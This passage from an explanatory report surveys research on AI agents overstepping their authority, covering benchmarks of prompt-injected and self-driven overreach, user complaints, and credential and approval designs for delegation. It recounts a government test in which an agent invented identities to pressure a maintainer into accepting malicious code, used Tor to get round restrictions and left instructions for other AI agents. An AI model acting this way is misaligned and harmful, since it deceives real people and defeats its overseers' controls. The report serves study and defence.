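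Agents were also not clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. This was tested on 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do such harm. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% of the time when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another 87 pairs differed in whether the pressure on the agent was ordinary or malicious. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%), and this held for all four models. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to distrust suspicious instructions, but an ambiguous request from a genuine user doesn't look suspicious. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

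The comparison does not show that injection is less dangerous. Both tasks in a pair push the agent towards the same kind of forbidden action, while a real attacker would look for the most damaging action available. An attacker could also keep rewriting the injected text until it worked, which the benchmark's fixed tasks do not allow.

Single runs also understate the risk to someone who uses an agent repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of these 720 combinations of task and configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts.

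### How far the 19.2% figure reaches

The evidence from Zhang and colleagues doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built every task around a pressure to overstep, and most everyday tasks may contain no such pressure. They drew the real cases behind the tasks from public, English-language sources, and they acknowledge that these may reflect which failures people report. The 19.2% also covers both routes, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text. The 23.5% is the better measure of overreach under pressure, though it comes only from the paired tasks.

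The benchmark could also miss some cases where agents exceed their authority. It counts only the forbidden actions listed in advance for each task, and its runs, limited to five minutes and 35 turns, were too short to reveal problems that develop over days.

The verdicts came from another model, Claude Opus 5.5. A human annotator who had not seen its answers reviewed 100 runs and agreed with it on 97 of the verdicts about authority. In one disagreement, a user had asked an agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought this exceeded the instruction, while the model treated the extra details as context. The disagreement was about what the user's instruction covered, not what the agent had sent.

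Another limitation is that the simulated user has one fixed intention and answers consistently, whereas real people change their minds, give conflicting instructions and are sometimes unavailable.

### Capable models and tempting shortcuts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a second benchmark, which contains no attackers. It defines "authorization drift" as an agent expanding its own authority while pursuing the user's goal. In the main example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. The agent could write the draft from those details, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve it.

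The researchers represent the limits of a task as a boundary with four parts:

B = (D, T, S, H)

The agent's boundary has four parts: D is the data it may use, T the tools it may use, S the scope of its task, and H how long it may continue. An agent drifts if at least one action in a run crosses any part of this boundary and no injected instruction caused the crossing.

The benchmark has 648 tasks. Each has a permitted route that takes some effort and a forbidden shortcut. Information returned by a tool makes the shortcut look useful but contains no instruction to take it. The researchers tested 13 models and collected 25,207 runs. Software detected drift by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of forbidden ones, and a model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

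The models that completed the most tasks also tended to drift the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five models from the Qwen family each succeeded in at least 90% of runs and drifted in 43% to 61%. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% but succeeded in 27%, which suggests it often did too little to cross a boundary. None of the 13 models had both a high success rate and a low drift rate. Size alone did not explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than the smallest.

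In 86.18% of the tasks analysed, at least one run achieved the goal without crossing the boundary, so most tasks did not require drift. The most common problem was collecting too much data, usually early in a run. Agents that went beyond the requested task or carried on for too long tended to do so in the second half of a run.

A more elaborate harness, which separates planning from execution, reduced drift in three of the four models tested with it. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. The harness appears to have reduced drift largely by making the agent less able to do the work.

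AuthorizationBench found no relationship between task success and overstepping, but three of its four models completed about 95% of their tasks. With so little variation in ability, it could hardly have detected the pattern that Cao and colleagues found among models with success rates from 27% to 93%.

Cao and colleagues call the drift benchmark a stress test and say that it does not estimate how common drift is, so its higher rates do not mean that agents drift in half of their ordinary work. Most tasks contain six separate opportunities to drift. To pass the automatic quality check, a task also had to cause two trial models to drift at least twice in eight attempts. One of those trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of the 13 models tested.

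Some of the boundaries are also debatable because they rest partly on unwritten professional norms. One employer might object to an agent reading a customer's history before drafting an email, while another might expect it. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them and the success criteria were valid in 70%.

### What users complain about

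Benchmarks contain only the failures their designers thought to include. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what people encounter in practice, using 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used a model to identify accounts of agents that had carried out a task in ways the user did not expect. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

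In 15.7% of the reports, an agent failed to respect the limits of its autonomy. About half of these described agents doing work outside the task. The next largest category described agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. Users also reported agents that bypassed security controls, acted outside an advisory role or gave other agents excessive permissions. The 15.7% also includes the opposite complaint, that an agent asked for permission unnecessarily, which made up 1.2% of all reports.

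Another 13.0% of reports described agents that ignored an explicit instruction, and 11.5% described agents that departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. The researchers place these in a different group, but some would also count as overreach. If a manager tells the invoice agent to prepare payments but not send them, and it sends them anyway, it has disobeyed an instruction and exceeded its authority.

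These percentages are shares of reported failures and do not measure how often failures occur. People tend to post about frustrating or unusual experiences, and most of the Reddit communities discuss programming or running models on one's own computer. As a check, the researchers showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. The ranking from their answers had almost no correlation with the ranking from Reddit.

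Users in the survey also considered the more serious kinds of failure harder to notice. Only five of the 17 people who assessed the bypassing of security controls said they had experienced it, while 13 of 16 had encountered flattery. Mittal and colleagues suggest that security bypasses may happen where users do not see them, whereas flattery is visible in the agent's replies.

### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

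In both benchmarks, agents work with simulated services and cannot harm real people. In July 2026, however, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given them a difficult cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations.

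Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions were not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

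Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it was trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not specifically told them not to use that access for anything else or not to manipulate people, because it had not thought that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

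AISI had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, as it often does to measure a model's full abilities. The public cannot obtain the models in this configuration, and AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test.

No agent broke out of the isolated environment in which AISI ran it, so *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls the incident an authority failure, in which an agent misuses access it already has. In a containment failure, by contrast, an agent defeats security controls to gain more access. Bhushan's example is an OpenAI evaluation in which models broke through isolation controls and entered other organisations' systems. The distinction is useful, but the AISI case does not fit it perfectly, because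 the agent used Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

The incident also connects the two routes. The agent left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, so its overreach became an attempt to manipulate their reasoning. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these.

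AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

### How these actions appear in records

A conventional access log records which agent acted, which user it acted for, what it did to which resource, and whether the permission check passed. When an agent has been manipulated, all of those entries can still be accurate and look normal.

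The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that CISA announced in May, uses a purchasing agent to illustrate the problem. In Haunted Lighthouse's (2026) summary of the scenario, a firm gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions took place under a trusted identity.

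A reviewer can also mistake an authorized action for an unauthorized one. Suppose the finance manager approves a new supplier in the afternoon and phones a colleague that night to have the agent pay the supplier's urgent invoice. The log shows a payment at an unusual hour to a payee the firm has never used, and it does not record the call, so a reviewer might reasonably suspect fraud.

The table compares four payments by the invoice agent. All four are within its permissions.

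| What happened | How the log entry looks | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The manager orders a payment, and the supplier has really changed banks | Normal | The manager's instruction and the supplier's confirmation |
| A stranger plants a new account number in an invoice, and the model uses it | Normal | Where the account number came from |
| With no attacker involved, the agent pays an invoice that is not due until next month | Normal | The due date and the limits of the manager's instruction |
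| The manager orders an urgent payment to a new supplier by telephone | Suspicious | The telephone call |

A more detailed log would help with some of these cases. If it included the account number, for example, a reviewer could notice the change of bank, but not whether the supplier or a thief had provided the new number. Even with a full decision record, a reviewer would also need a record of the manager's instruction to determine whether the manager wanted the payment.

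AISI's investigators needed much more than a list of permitted connections to find out what the agents had been doing. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and they learned of it on 28 July, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor. They then used software to search the transcripts of all the runs and had experts read them. In AuthorizationBench, a human judge and a model judge had the complete run and a written list of forbidden actions, and still disagreed about authority in three cases out of 100.

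## How can a system check whose authority stands behind an action?

Common-law courts settled long ago how far one person can act for another. Suppose a firm tells an employee to order up to $1,000 of paper, and the employee orders a $9,000 printer. The employee had no actual authority to buy the printer. The firm may still have to pay if its own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the employee had authority, which lawyers call apparent authority. The employee normally can't pass the job to someone else without the firm's consent.

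An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this legal sense, but similar disputes arise. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks who is responsible when an agent exceeds a travel budget or buys something its user told it not to buy. Anyone answering would want to know who was involved, what authority each had and what each did.

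The legal distinction also applies to the invoice agent's dealings with the bank. The manager's instruction to pay this week's invoices gives the agent actual authority, but the bank sees only the agent's credential. If the credential covers all payments, the agent appears to have far more authority than the manager gave it. Most work on agent identity tries to reduce this mismatch by including more of what the manager authorized in the credential, in a form the bank can check.

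### What a delegated credential contains

A delegated credential is a signed record that a principal has allowed an agent to act. An authorisation server, run by the firm or by a company it trusts, issues the credential and signs it so that the bank can detect any alteration. The invoice agent's credential might look like this:

| Part | Hypothetical entry | What the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
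| Principal | The finance manager | Whether this person may order payments for the firm |
| Agent | The invoice agent | Whether the request comes from this agent |
| Task | Pay the supplier invoices due this week | Only the limits that someone has spelled out, such as $5,000 per payment |
| Intended recipient | The bank's payment service | Whether the credential is meant for this bank |
| Expiry time | 10:30 on Monday | Whether the time has passed |

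The task is the hardest part to check. The bank has no list of the firm's invoices, so its software can't determine which ones are "due this week". Someone has to translate the phrase into operations, amounts and payees before the bank can enforce it. The manager has to rely on the agent to follow whatever the translation leaves out.

Identifying the agent can also be difficult. Flanagan reports on a discussion of OAuth's client identifiers at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan notes that people in the field have not always distinguished carefully between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A firm might run fifty copies of the invoice agent at once. If they all share an identifier, an investigator cannot tell from the credential which copy made a payment.

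### Recording who acts for whom

The standard way to produce such a credential is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in January 2020. Suppose the invoice agent reads invoices but leaves payments to a second program, a payment agent. The exchange could then go as follows.

1. The manager signs in and starts the task, and the harness receives a token that identifies the manager.
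2. The harness sends this token to the authorisation server along with one that identifies the invoice agent, and asks for a token that works only for payments at the bank.
3. The server checks the request against its own policy. If the policy allows it, the server issues a token with the manager as the subject and the invoice agent as the current actor.
4. When the payment agent takes over, it exchanges this token for another, which lists the payment agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one.

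The relevant part of the final token would look like this, with "sub" standing for subject and "act" for actor:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, and each nested entry identifies the previous one. A reader can follow the chain from the program making the request back to the manager.

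The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names the manager and has no "act" entry, so the bank cannot distinguish the agent from the manager. A similar problem arises without token exchange when people run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show who did something so that the person cannot credibly deny it. The manager could blame the agent for a payment, or the firm could blame the manager for the agent's mistake, and the records would be consistent with either claim.

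An actor chain is mostly a record and does little to limit what anyone can do. Under RFC 8693, services are to base access decisions on the token's main entries and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The exchange can narrow a token to fewer services or operations, but as Silverlock notes, the server's policy determines what access the new token grants, so a careless policy could give the payment agent more access than the invoice agent had.

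The obvious safeguard is a rule that authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the rule for step k of a chain as

scope_k ⊆ scope_(k−1)

which means that each agent's scope must lie within the scope of the agent before it. A specification called Transaction Tokens, which NIST lists among those still emerging, aims to carry the details of an authorisation along such a chain so that each step narrows it. Narrowing alone doesn't control totals, though. Wei and Xiong's two agents, which each make the one purchase that the task allows, would both satisfy the rule.

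### Proof of possession

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it until it expires or someone revokes it. Cline's stolen publishing token worked the same way.

RFC 9449, which the IETF published in September 2023, makes a stolen token much less useful. The harness creates a public key and a matching secret key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For every request, the harness signs a short statement with the secret key, and the bank checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who has the token but not the secret key cannot produce a valid statement. In Silverlock's design the model never receives the secret key, so text in an invoice cannot make the model reveal it.

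The signed statement covers the request's HTTP method (roughly, whether it fetches or submits something) and the web address it goes to, but not the body, the query parameters at the end of the address, or the arguments of a tool call. When the invoice agent orders a payment, the payee, amount and account number would normally be in the body. A payment to the supplier's old account and one to the stranger's account would have the same method and address, so the proof would be equally valid for both.

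A component between the harness and the bank could therefore change the account number without invalidating the proof. Signing the body as well would prevent that, but it would not help if a manipulated model chose the wrong account, because the harness would sign that request like any other.

Silverlock therefore puts the remaining check in the harness. Before a request runs, the harness assembles a complete description of it, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and any arguments that affect what the request can reach. It freezes this description, checks it against the task's limits and executes exactly what it checked. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reaches the same conclusion.

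### Credentials for a single task

A token can be correctly bound to its holder and still grant far too much authority. Silverlock proposes issuing a new credential for each task. Each credential encodes "this is agent X, acting for principal H, to do task T" and expires by the time the task ends.

The scope comes from a template that a person writes once for each kind of task. Silverlock's example is a template that lets a bookkeeping job read three tables and post to one channel. Each time the job starts, software calculates an upper limit on what that run may do:

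limit = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent's authority

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in all three sets remain. The organisation's and data owner's policies can then reduce the limit further. If a junior colleague who may pay at most $2,000 starts the invoice agent, the limit for that run is $2,000, even though the template and the agent's own permissions both allow $5,000. The same calculation would stop the employee who uses an agent with broad access to get salary records, which is a standard example of the confused deputy problem.

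The agent can request less authority than the limit allows, but not more. The system checks the original limit again whenever the credential is renewed during a long run, and renewal cannot extend the run's maximum lifetime. If the work needs wider authority, someone has to authorise a new task.

Templates keep the number of policies manageable, since a firm needs one for each kind of task rather than one for each run. But the principal then approves a kind of task in advance and doesn't order each run. In Silverlock's main example, a scheduler starts an agent every night to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers. The authority for each run comes from whoever approved the template, perhaps months earlier, and a credential issued that night cannot show whether that person would still approve.

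A template also has to leave the agent enough room to do its work. An invoice template that allows payments to any approved supplier would also allow the $3,000 payment to a supplier that has not billed the firm. The template for the nightly job names a single recipient, which leaves much less room for error. The invoice template cannot do the same, because the manager starts the invoice agent to work out whom to pay.

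### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

The credentials described so far specify what an agent may do in general, but the bank or the harness must still judge each request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that the agent's software attach to each request a cryptographic proof that the request satisfies a particular policy.

They use a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The firm might want to show the bank that a payment complies with its internal rules without disclosing the manager's spending limit or the terms of a supplier's contract. The bank, or a gateway in front of it, sees only a public statement:

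x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

Here id stands for the agent, and h_q and h_c are commitments to the request and its context. A commitment fixes the contents without revealing them. The context could include the state of the account or the level of risk. The policy's identifier is pid, n is a number that may be used only once, and t is a time. The agent's side keeps the private material, which includes its secret key, the actual request and context, and any confidential attributes.

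The proof shows that four conditions hold together:

BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

BindPrincipal means whoever made the proof knows the secret behind id. (The paper uses "principal" for the requesting agent, not the manager.) BindRequest and BindContext mean the private request and context match their commitments, and SatisfyPolicy means the policy accepts them. Each condition blocks a different misuse. Without BindRequest, for example, someone could attach one payment's proof to another payment. The gateway also rejects any proof whose number it has seen before or whose time is outside an allowed window.

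The researchers built a prototype, which covers only part of this scheme.

| Part of the scheme | State of the prototype |
|---|---|
| The proof belongs to one agent | Implemented |
| The proof belongs to one request | Implemented for a whole plan, but not with separate entries for each action and resource |
| The request satisfies the policy | Implemented for rules fixed in advance, but the public statement does not identify the policy version |
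| The proof belongs to one context | Not implemented |
| Nobody can use the proof twice | Implemented by the gateway, outside the proof |
| The action that runs is the one that was proved | Not implemented, and an open problem |

The researchers list test cases for the parts already built, such as a wrong secret, an altered request, attributes that fail the policy and a reused number. They say these cases are not a full security evaluation. No independent auditor has checked the cryptographic code, and no test involved a chain of several agents. The cases cover misuse of a proof, but not whether a language model can be led to ask for the wrong thing.

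Proofs look fast enough for occasional use. Over 20 runs with one small policy, preparing and generating a proof took about 0.41 seconds on average, and checking it took about 0.31 seconds. Both figures include the software's startup time, so a better-engineered version should be faster. The delay could still add up in a turn with hundreds of tool calls. Proving a whole plan once would take less time, but something else would then have to ensure that the agent follows the plan.

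Two weaknesses would remain even in a finished version. First, the proof's value depends on the encoded policy. If the firm encoded its current rules, which ignore account numbers, the agent's software could produce a valid proof for the redirected $4,800 payment. Second, the four conditions do not require anyone trustworthy to vouch for the private attributes. Unless the policy requires, say, a signature from the firm's personnel system, a dishonest agent could supply whatever attributes the policy accepts.

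The proof that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe establishes that a committed request satisfies an encoded policy. They state explicitly that committing to a request does not show the agent's internal intent. The proof also does not show that the request ran unchanged. For that, they suggest adding evidence from the moment of execution, such as a signed receipt or specially protected hardware.

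### The state of the standards

No agreed standard yet covers all of this. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues at NIST asked the public how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how an organisation can tie that action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. It also asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a way that others can verify. It named candidate technologies, including OAuth and the SPIFFE framework, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

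The comment period ended on 2 April, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a March submission to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed answers agents expect from access systems and what organisations have deployed.

NIST has since published guidance in pieces. Its August post argued for applying existing identity practices, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. On 27 October came a set of design principles by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with three colleagues. The larger project is meant to end in a practice guide based on working examples, but it has not reached that stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,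 the project page of the NIST centre in charge, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and replaces the concept paper's "AI".)

The project also concentrates initially on agents inside an organisation, which controls both the agents and many of the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The work would therefore help the firm manage its invoice agent, but the bank would still need a way to decide how to handle a request from an unfamiliar customer's agent.

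The IETF's work so far consists of Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that carry no IETF endorsement. The draft by Jiang and colleagues analyses what can go wrong when a request passes through several agents. It lists seven threats and nine requirements but deliberately defines no protocol.

Two of the threats arise before any agent starts work. A malicious app on the same phone might forge a request that seems to come from the user, or a genuine app might make a serious request in the background without the user's consent. Jiang and colleagues therefore want systems to verify where a request came from, and whether that source is allowed to make it, before accepting it.

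Threats also arise as a request passes from one agent to another. An encrypted connection protects a message between two agents, but it does not stop a compromised agent from changing a budget in the message before passing it on. An uncompromised agent can also do damage by dropping a limit when it shortens a long conversation or by reinterpreting a vague phrase. After three or four such steps, the final action may be far from what the user asked for, even if every message arrived intact. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two traces that this can leave. One is an action that violates a limit that is present, and the other is the absence of a check that should have happened, which is harder to spot in a log.

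Some drafts do define protocols. AAuth, by Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, was in its ninth numbered revision by July 2026. It gives each running agent its own identity and covers tool permissions, delayed authorisation and audit. An agent can also carry a "mission". Another draft, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, uses the same name for a different extension of OAuth, for agents that communicate with users by phone or text message. Silverlock thinks Hardt's version could implement part of Cloudflare's model but avoids relying on it. The model needs credentials that are short-lived, limited to a task, bound to their holder and attributable to someone, and any protocol that provides these would work.

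More detailed credentials reduce privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a set price and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their current employer finding out. An airline that received all of this as evidence of the agent's authority would learn far more than it needs to sell a ticket. If several services could link the agent's credentials, they could build a detailed profile of the person it acts for. Flanagan points out that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

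### When an agent serves several people

Every design so far assumes that one principal stands behind each action. Many firms instead put a single agent in a shared workspace, where it answers whoever asks.

Silverlock describes an agent that works for both Alice and Bob. Alice, but not Bob, may see the company's revenue figures. The agent summarises a discussion using a document that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. If it draws on the summary, it may give Bob information that the company chose to keep from him. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Storing answers for reuse increases the risk, because an answer prepared with Alice's access rights may later go to Bob.

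An actor chain does not track whose rights were used to obtain the text in a model's prompt. It can record accurately that the agent worked for Alice at 10:00 and for Bob at 10:05, and both tokens can be valid. But by 10:05 the prompt contains text obtained with Alice's rights, and nothing in Bob's token describes that text. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues raise the related question of how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources, when each source might be harmless alone.

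A system could label every document, tool result and stored answer with the authority under which the agent obtained it. Software would compare the labels with the current user's rights before the material enters the prompt, and again before an answer leaves. Between those checks, however, a model might read ten labelled documents and write one new paragraph, and it can't be relied on to track which label belongs to which sentence. Software could give the paragraph the strictest of the ten labels, but users with limited rights would soon be unable to see most of the agent's answers.

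Silverlock is "not comfortable saying" that anyone can build end-to-end access control for several principals today, and knows of no widely deployed system that does it. Cloudflare's own model avoids the problem by fixing a single authority before each task starts. A shared agent can either keep each person's work separate or use only information that everyone may see, but both options lose some of the benefit of sharing.

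Silverlock supports this assessment with two studies from 2026. Yang and colleagues found that agents serving several users set priorities inconsistently when the users' goals conflicted, and violated privacy more as conversations went on. The other study, by Fu and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called CI-Work, for which Silverlock cites privacy-violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% and leakage of up to 26.7% in simulated office work. CI-Work tests contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting it came from. This is broader than the case of two users with different permissions, so the figures suggest that agents often disclose too much at work, but they do not measure how often a shared agent leaks one user's data to another.

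Conflicting orders cause trouble even when no secrets are involved. Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent to pay a supplier, and the head of purchasing tells it to hold the payment because the goods arrived damaged. Both have properly delegated authority to the agent. Their credentials identify them but contain no rule about whose instruction prevails. Unless the firm has written one, the model will choose.

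### What a valid chain proves

Suppose the firm adopts every measure that works for a single principal, and the agent then proposes the $4,800 payment to the account number in the invoice. The authorisation server's signature is genuine, the chain leads from the payment agent through the invoice agent to the finance manager, and the harness proves that it holds the right key. The task has not expired, and the amount is within its limit.

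The bank can conclude from this that the manager delegated the payment of invoices to this agent, within these limits and until this time. That rules out a thief with a stolen token, a program that nobody authorised and, if the server's policy is sound, a second agent that has widened its own scope. The firm can also see whose delegation the agent was using, which is where any inquiry into responsibility would start.

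The chain does not show that the manager wanted $4,800 to go to that account. The account number came from the invoice, and no link records where the agent got it. The chain would look the same if the supplier had really changed banks, or if the agent had made the mistaken $3,000 payment.

An action can also be authorized even when its chain of credentials is incomplete. If a manager orders an urgent payment by telephone, the call leaves no credential, so a bank that required a complete chain would refuse a payment the manager wants.

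## When does a person's approval make an action legitimate?

The credentials behind the $4,800 payment do not show whether the manager wants the money to go to the new account. The simplest way to find out is to hold the payment and ask the manager. If the manager is entitled to order the payment and says yes, a principal has approved this account and this amount. But that approval covers only the payment described in the question, and it does little to make the payment legitimate if the manager had no way to judge it.

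### What an approval has to fix

If a manager answers yes to the prompt "Allow the agent to pay this supplier?", the approval could cover any amount, account and number of payments until someone withdraws it. To approve one payment, the manager has to approve a specific operation, with specific arguments and a specific recipient, for a limited time. The harness then has to run that same request. In Cloudflare's model, as Silverlock describes it, each approval has a fixed resource, scope and lifetime.

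A European regulation on electronic payments contains a similar rule, called dynamic linking. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires a payment provider that applies strong authentication to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. For the invoice agent, "payee" would have to mean the account as well as the name, because the redirected payment carries an approved supplier's name.

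*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies the same idea to customer-service agents. Software outside the model writes the confirmation message from the proposed action and the current records, so the model cannot describe the action misleadingly. Only an exact "CONFIRM" from the user counts as approval. Each confirmation allows one execution, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. The design also separates information from permission. If the agent asks why a customer wants to cancel an order, the answer supplies a missing detail but does not authorise the cancellation.

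If an approval isn't bound to a specific action, the action that runs may differ from the one the user approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite research that calls this "approval laundering". Their own design checks the request again if its arguments change after the review.

Even when a person approves an exact command, the approval may not determine what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To determine the operation, the approval would have to cover the script's contents too.

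Refusals are just as narrow as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that developers build agents to look for another way to complete the task when a user denies a request. This is often useful, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose rather than the particular permission. If a manager refuses a payment because the goods arrived damaged, an agent that then proposes paying half has followed the refusal literally without addressing the reason for it.

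An approval also does not override policy limits such as the firm's $5,000 ceiling. Silverlock lets a person release a high-risk action only if it already falls within the task's limits.

### What the approver can see

A person can approve exactly the action that runs and still not know what it does. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but a prompt that shows only the next step doesn't show that the agent put raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

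Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show people more information when asking for their approval. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
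| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last screen added a sentence explaining, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that showed this. People did better with this screen than with the plain log, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

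Even on the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Reviewers at work would see far fewer violations and might be less alert. At 33 seconds per call, reviewing a turn with a hundred tool calls would take them about 55 minutes.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as what happens when "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Silverlock writes that an approval is not a control if people always grant it, and compares approval fatigue to User Account Control in Windows, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they learned to ignore the prompts.

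Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval doesn't necessarily show growing trust either, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

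A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people might take more care with their own files.

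Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, was a factor in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved the action automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

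Silverlock's remedy is to keep approvals rare. Software allows actions inside the task's limits and denies those outside them, without asking anyone. People decide only whether to create or change the template for a kind of task, and whether to allow an action that is within the limits but risky enough to need separate approval. For the invoice agent, the firm might let payments to verified accounts go through and ask the manager only when an account has changed.

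Another way to ask for approval less often is to run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do, and approve them automatically there. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A sandbox helps less with payments, because the money has to leave the firm.

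Another option is to approve a whole plan at the start. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some may prefer a different way of doing the work. But a plan to "read the invoices and pay those due this week" contains no account numbers, because the agent has not yet opened the invoices. The manager would be approving the payments without knowing which accounts would receive the money.

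### What permission systems offer users

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users control what an agent may do. They found three recurring aims.

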